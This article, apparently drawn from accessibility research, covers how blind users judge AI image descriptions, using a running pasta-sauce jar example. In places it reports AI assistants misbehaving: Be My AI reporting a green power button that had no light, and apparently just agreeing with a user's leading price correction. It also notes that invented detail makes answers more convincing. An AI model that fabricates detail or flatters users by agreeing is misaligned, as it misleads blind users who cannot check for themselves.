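When participants heard only one description, they had nothing to compare it with and often judged it by its style. They flagged 24 claims, 13 for lack of detail and five for suggestive or uncertain language. They flagged another four because of their experience with AI tools, such as knowing that models often get numbers wrong. One woman distrusted a description of some medicine because it left out the dosage and ingredients, which she wanted to know.

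Lack of detail had some value as a clue in this study. Only five of the 24 flags were false alarms and one concerned an opinion, so at least seven of the 13 claims that people flagged for lack of detail were wrong or speculative. But the pictures were so difficult that almost any suspicion had a good chance of being right.

Detail is a misleading clue to whether an app has described the jar correctly. "A jar with red contents" is the answer least likely to be false, yet a listener who judges by detail would trust it less than "a jar of chunky tomato and basil pasta sauce." Invented detail would make the answer more convincing but less likely to be true. It would be more honest for the app to explain why its answer is vague, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether an explanation removes the listener's suspicion.

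A missing hedge can mislead too. One participant judged a description of a graph of alcohol references in Taylor Swift's lyrics to be very reliable because "it didn't say 'perhaps' or 'there may be', it sounded more factual." Descriptions of that graph had among the most factual errors in the study. If an app hedges its guess about the jar but not its misreading of a graph, a listener who has learned to rely on hedges will be more likely to believe the misreading.

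Once participants had several descriptions, they nearly stopped judging by style. They based 97 of their 101 flags on differences between the descriptions when they used the list, and 112 of 118 when they used the combined version.

### Showing how much support a guess has

The merged text could show how many of the nine descriptions supported each claim. Suppose six of them call the jar pasta sauce and three call it salsa. The listener could hear this in any of four forms:

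| Form | What the listener hears | Ranked first by | Average rank (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | "Pasta sauce (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini, 1 of 3 Claude) or salsa (1 of 3 Gemini, 2 of 3 Claude)" | 5 people | 1.93 |
| Percentage | "Pasta sauce (67%) or salsa (33%)" | 4 people | 2.13 |
| None | "Pasta sauce or salsa" | 4 people | 2.80 |
| Words | "Pasta sauce (moderately supported) or salsa (poorly supported)" | 2 people | 3.13 |

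With 15 participants, the gap between the top two means little. People who preferred the source liked knowing which models a claim came from, although one pointed out that the listener has to keep a tally while listening. Those who wanted no indicator thought the text sounded more natural without one.

Several participants called the verbal version ambiguous or confusing, and the researchers' own sample text bears this out. In it, a glass tabletop is described as "poorly supported" and some books as "moderately supported," although each appeared in three of the nine descriptions.

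The percentage in "pasta sauce (67%)" is the share of descriptions that made that claim, but it sounds like the chance that the claim is right. "Six of nine descriptions say pasta sauce" is longer but much harder to misunderstand.

A low count can also mean either that the descriptions conflict or that most of them left a detail out. If three descriptions say "salsa" and six say "pasta sauce," some of them must be wrong, but if only one mentions a dent in the lid, the others may have left it out. One participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a crowded map because only some of the models had included it. The summary therefore listed contradictions and single mentions separately, but people still treated some single mentions as errors.

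### When the answers agree and are wrong

One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all the models agreed. Her confidence is reasonable if the models make different mistakes, but they can also make the same one. If every model mistakes a jar of salsa for pasta sauce because of its color, the summary will show full agreement on the wrong name.

Asking one app repeatedly is a weaker check. *Everyday Uncertainty* describes how a blind member of its team tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel, turning buttons on and off and rewording his question to see whether the app's answers were consistent. When he compared notes with his partner, he learned that the app had kept reporting things that weren't there, such as a green power button when the button had no light. He called this a turning point in his trust in the app.

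Switching apps may not help either, because two apps can run on the same model. Be My AI used GPT-4o when Chen and colleagues did their study, so trying a second app built on GPT-4o would have been little more than asking the same model again.

Even a trained person can repeat an AI's mistake. A participant told Tang and colleagues about an online post in which an AI had described a picture as a person's hands on a braille book. An interpreter from Aira, a paid service that connects blind people with sighted helpers, agreed with the description. When the picture was shared with a group, it looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. The interpreter may have seen a braille book partly because the AI had suggested one. It is safer to ask a helper "What is this?" before telling them what the app said.

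### Asking a follow-up question

*Say It My Way* examined how 11 blind people tried to steer Be My AI. It covers 418 interactions, 55 from a lab session and 363 from ten-day diaries. Most diary exchanges were short and successful. In the largest group, 286 interactions, the person typically got an answer within two rounds. Another 24 were struggles that typically lasted ten or eleven rounds, with mixed results.

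Participants often got more useful answers by saying what they needed. Some gave their purpose, such as following a low-carb diet, and asked whether a food would suit it. When one told the app she was blind and couldn't see the frame of the photo, it described where things were in relation to nearby objects. Another said her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked which way to move it.

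Many also broke a question into smaller ones. To find a box of food, one woman asked which shelf it was on, how far along it was, and whether anything was in front of it. Another woman said this took time but was "the only way" to be sure an answer was completely correct. Smaller questions can't guarantee that an answer is correct, but they make it easier to check. If the answer is that the box is on the second shelf, for example, the user can reach there to check.

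Corrections are less dependable. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the right price. It may have reread the tag, or it may only have agreed with him, because his question contained the answer. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had a white cane that Be My AI called a hiking pole, even after the person asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane.

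An open question is a better test because the model can't answer it by just agreeing. Asking "Which digits are on the price tag?" would have been more informative than suggesting $69.99. For the jar, "Which letters can you read?" is better than "Does it say pasta sauce?"

Some follow-up questions also get better answers than others. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app was fully correct on 77% of questions about visual features such as color, but only 68% of requests to verify something. A person holding the jar can often check a feature by hand as well. One participant in the test with nine descriptions noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said that if he were holding it, he could feel the shape and would distrust whichever model was wrong.

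If a description gets an object's shape wrong, the reader has good reason to doubt the rest of it. Getting the shape right is little evidence that the name is correct, though, since a model can correctly describe a jar as round and still misread the label.

### Asking for a better photo

Developers already allow some assistants to ask for another picture. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) prints instructions, adapted from Be My AI's own, that let the model ask for more details or a photo from a different angle when it can't solve the problem at first. The types of failure listed in *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judging answers to blind users, include definitive answers about blurry or ambiguous images and guidance that gives the user nothing concrete to do.

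Much of the advice people now get would fall into that second category. Several participants in *Say It My Way* asked Be My AI how to take a better picture, and it told them to hold the camera steady or make sure the room was well lit. The problem was usually that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame. One woman took three photos of a razor's box, missed the part with the instructions each time, and gave up.

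People can't easily work out for themselves what is wrong with a photo. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo was not good enough. One wrote that it is not enough to call a photo bad, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it." The respondent added that many users have been blind since birth and have no experience of how photos work.

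Live guidance has its own problems. Seeing AI's document mode announces which edges of the page are in view, but not which way or how far to move the phone. The user has to work out that "left edge" may mean moving it to the right. Round containers such as bottles are harder still, because the user has to turn the container, not just move the phone, to bring the back into view.

Useful advice therefore gives the object to move, the direction and the distance, as in "turn the jar a quarter turn to the left" rather than "adjust the angle." But the model has to get the direction right, and in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, nearly a third of its answers about location contained an error. After each new photo, the app should report whether more of the label is visible, so that a person who has followed a wrong direction finds out after one photo instead of five.

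### From a guess to a label

Suppose someone photographs the jar with one hand while holding it in the other. The label comes out blurred, and the app replies, "Red contents, probably pasta sauce, but could be salsa. The label is too blurry to read." If either would do for dinner, the person doesn't need to check further.

Tonight's recipe needs pasta sauce, so they ask how to take a better picture. The app suggests putting the jar on the counter and holding the phone with both hands. This fixes the blur, but the second photo shows only part of the label. The app says, "I can read the letters N-A-R-A. The word starts around the left side of the jar. Give the jar a quarter turn so the front moves to your right."

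The person may already suspect "marinara." They turn the jar, take a third photo and ask the app what the whole word is, without mentioning their guess. The app answers, "The label reads 'Marinara.'"

The reading could still be wrong, since all three answers came from the same model. But the person worked out the word before the app did, and if they remember buying marinara last week, they have evidence that doesn't depend on the app. If they don't remember, they can smell the sauce before it goes in the pan. If the third photo had also failed, it would have been better to suggest asking a sighted volunteer than taking a fourth photo.

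None of the three photos shows the list of ingredients. A person with an allergy still needs either someone to read them that list, or a clear photo of it for the app to read and a second source to check the app's reading.
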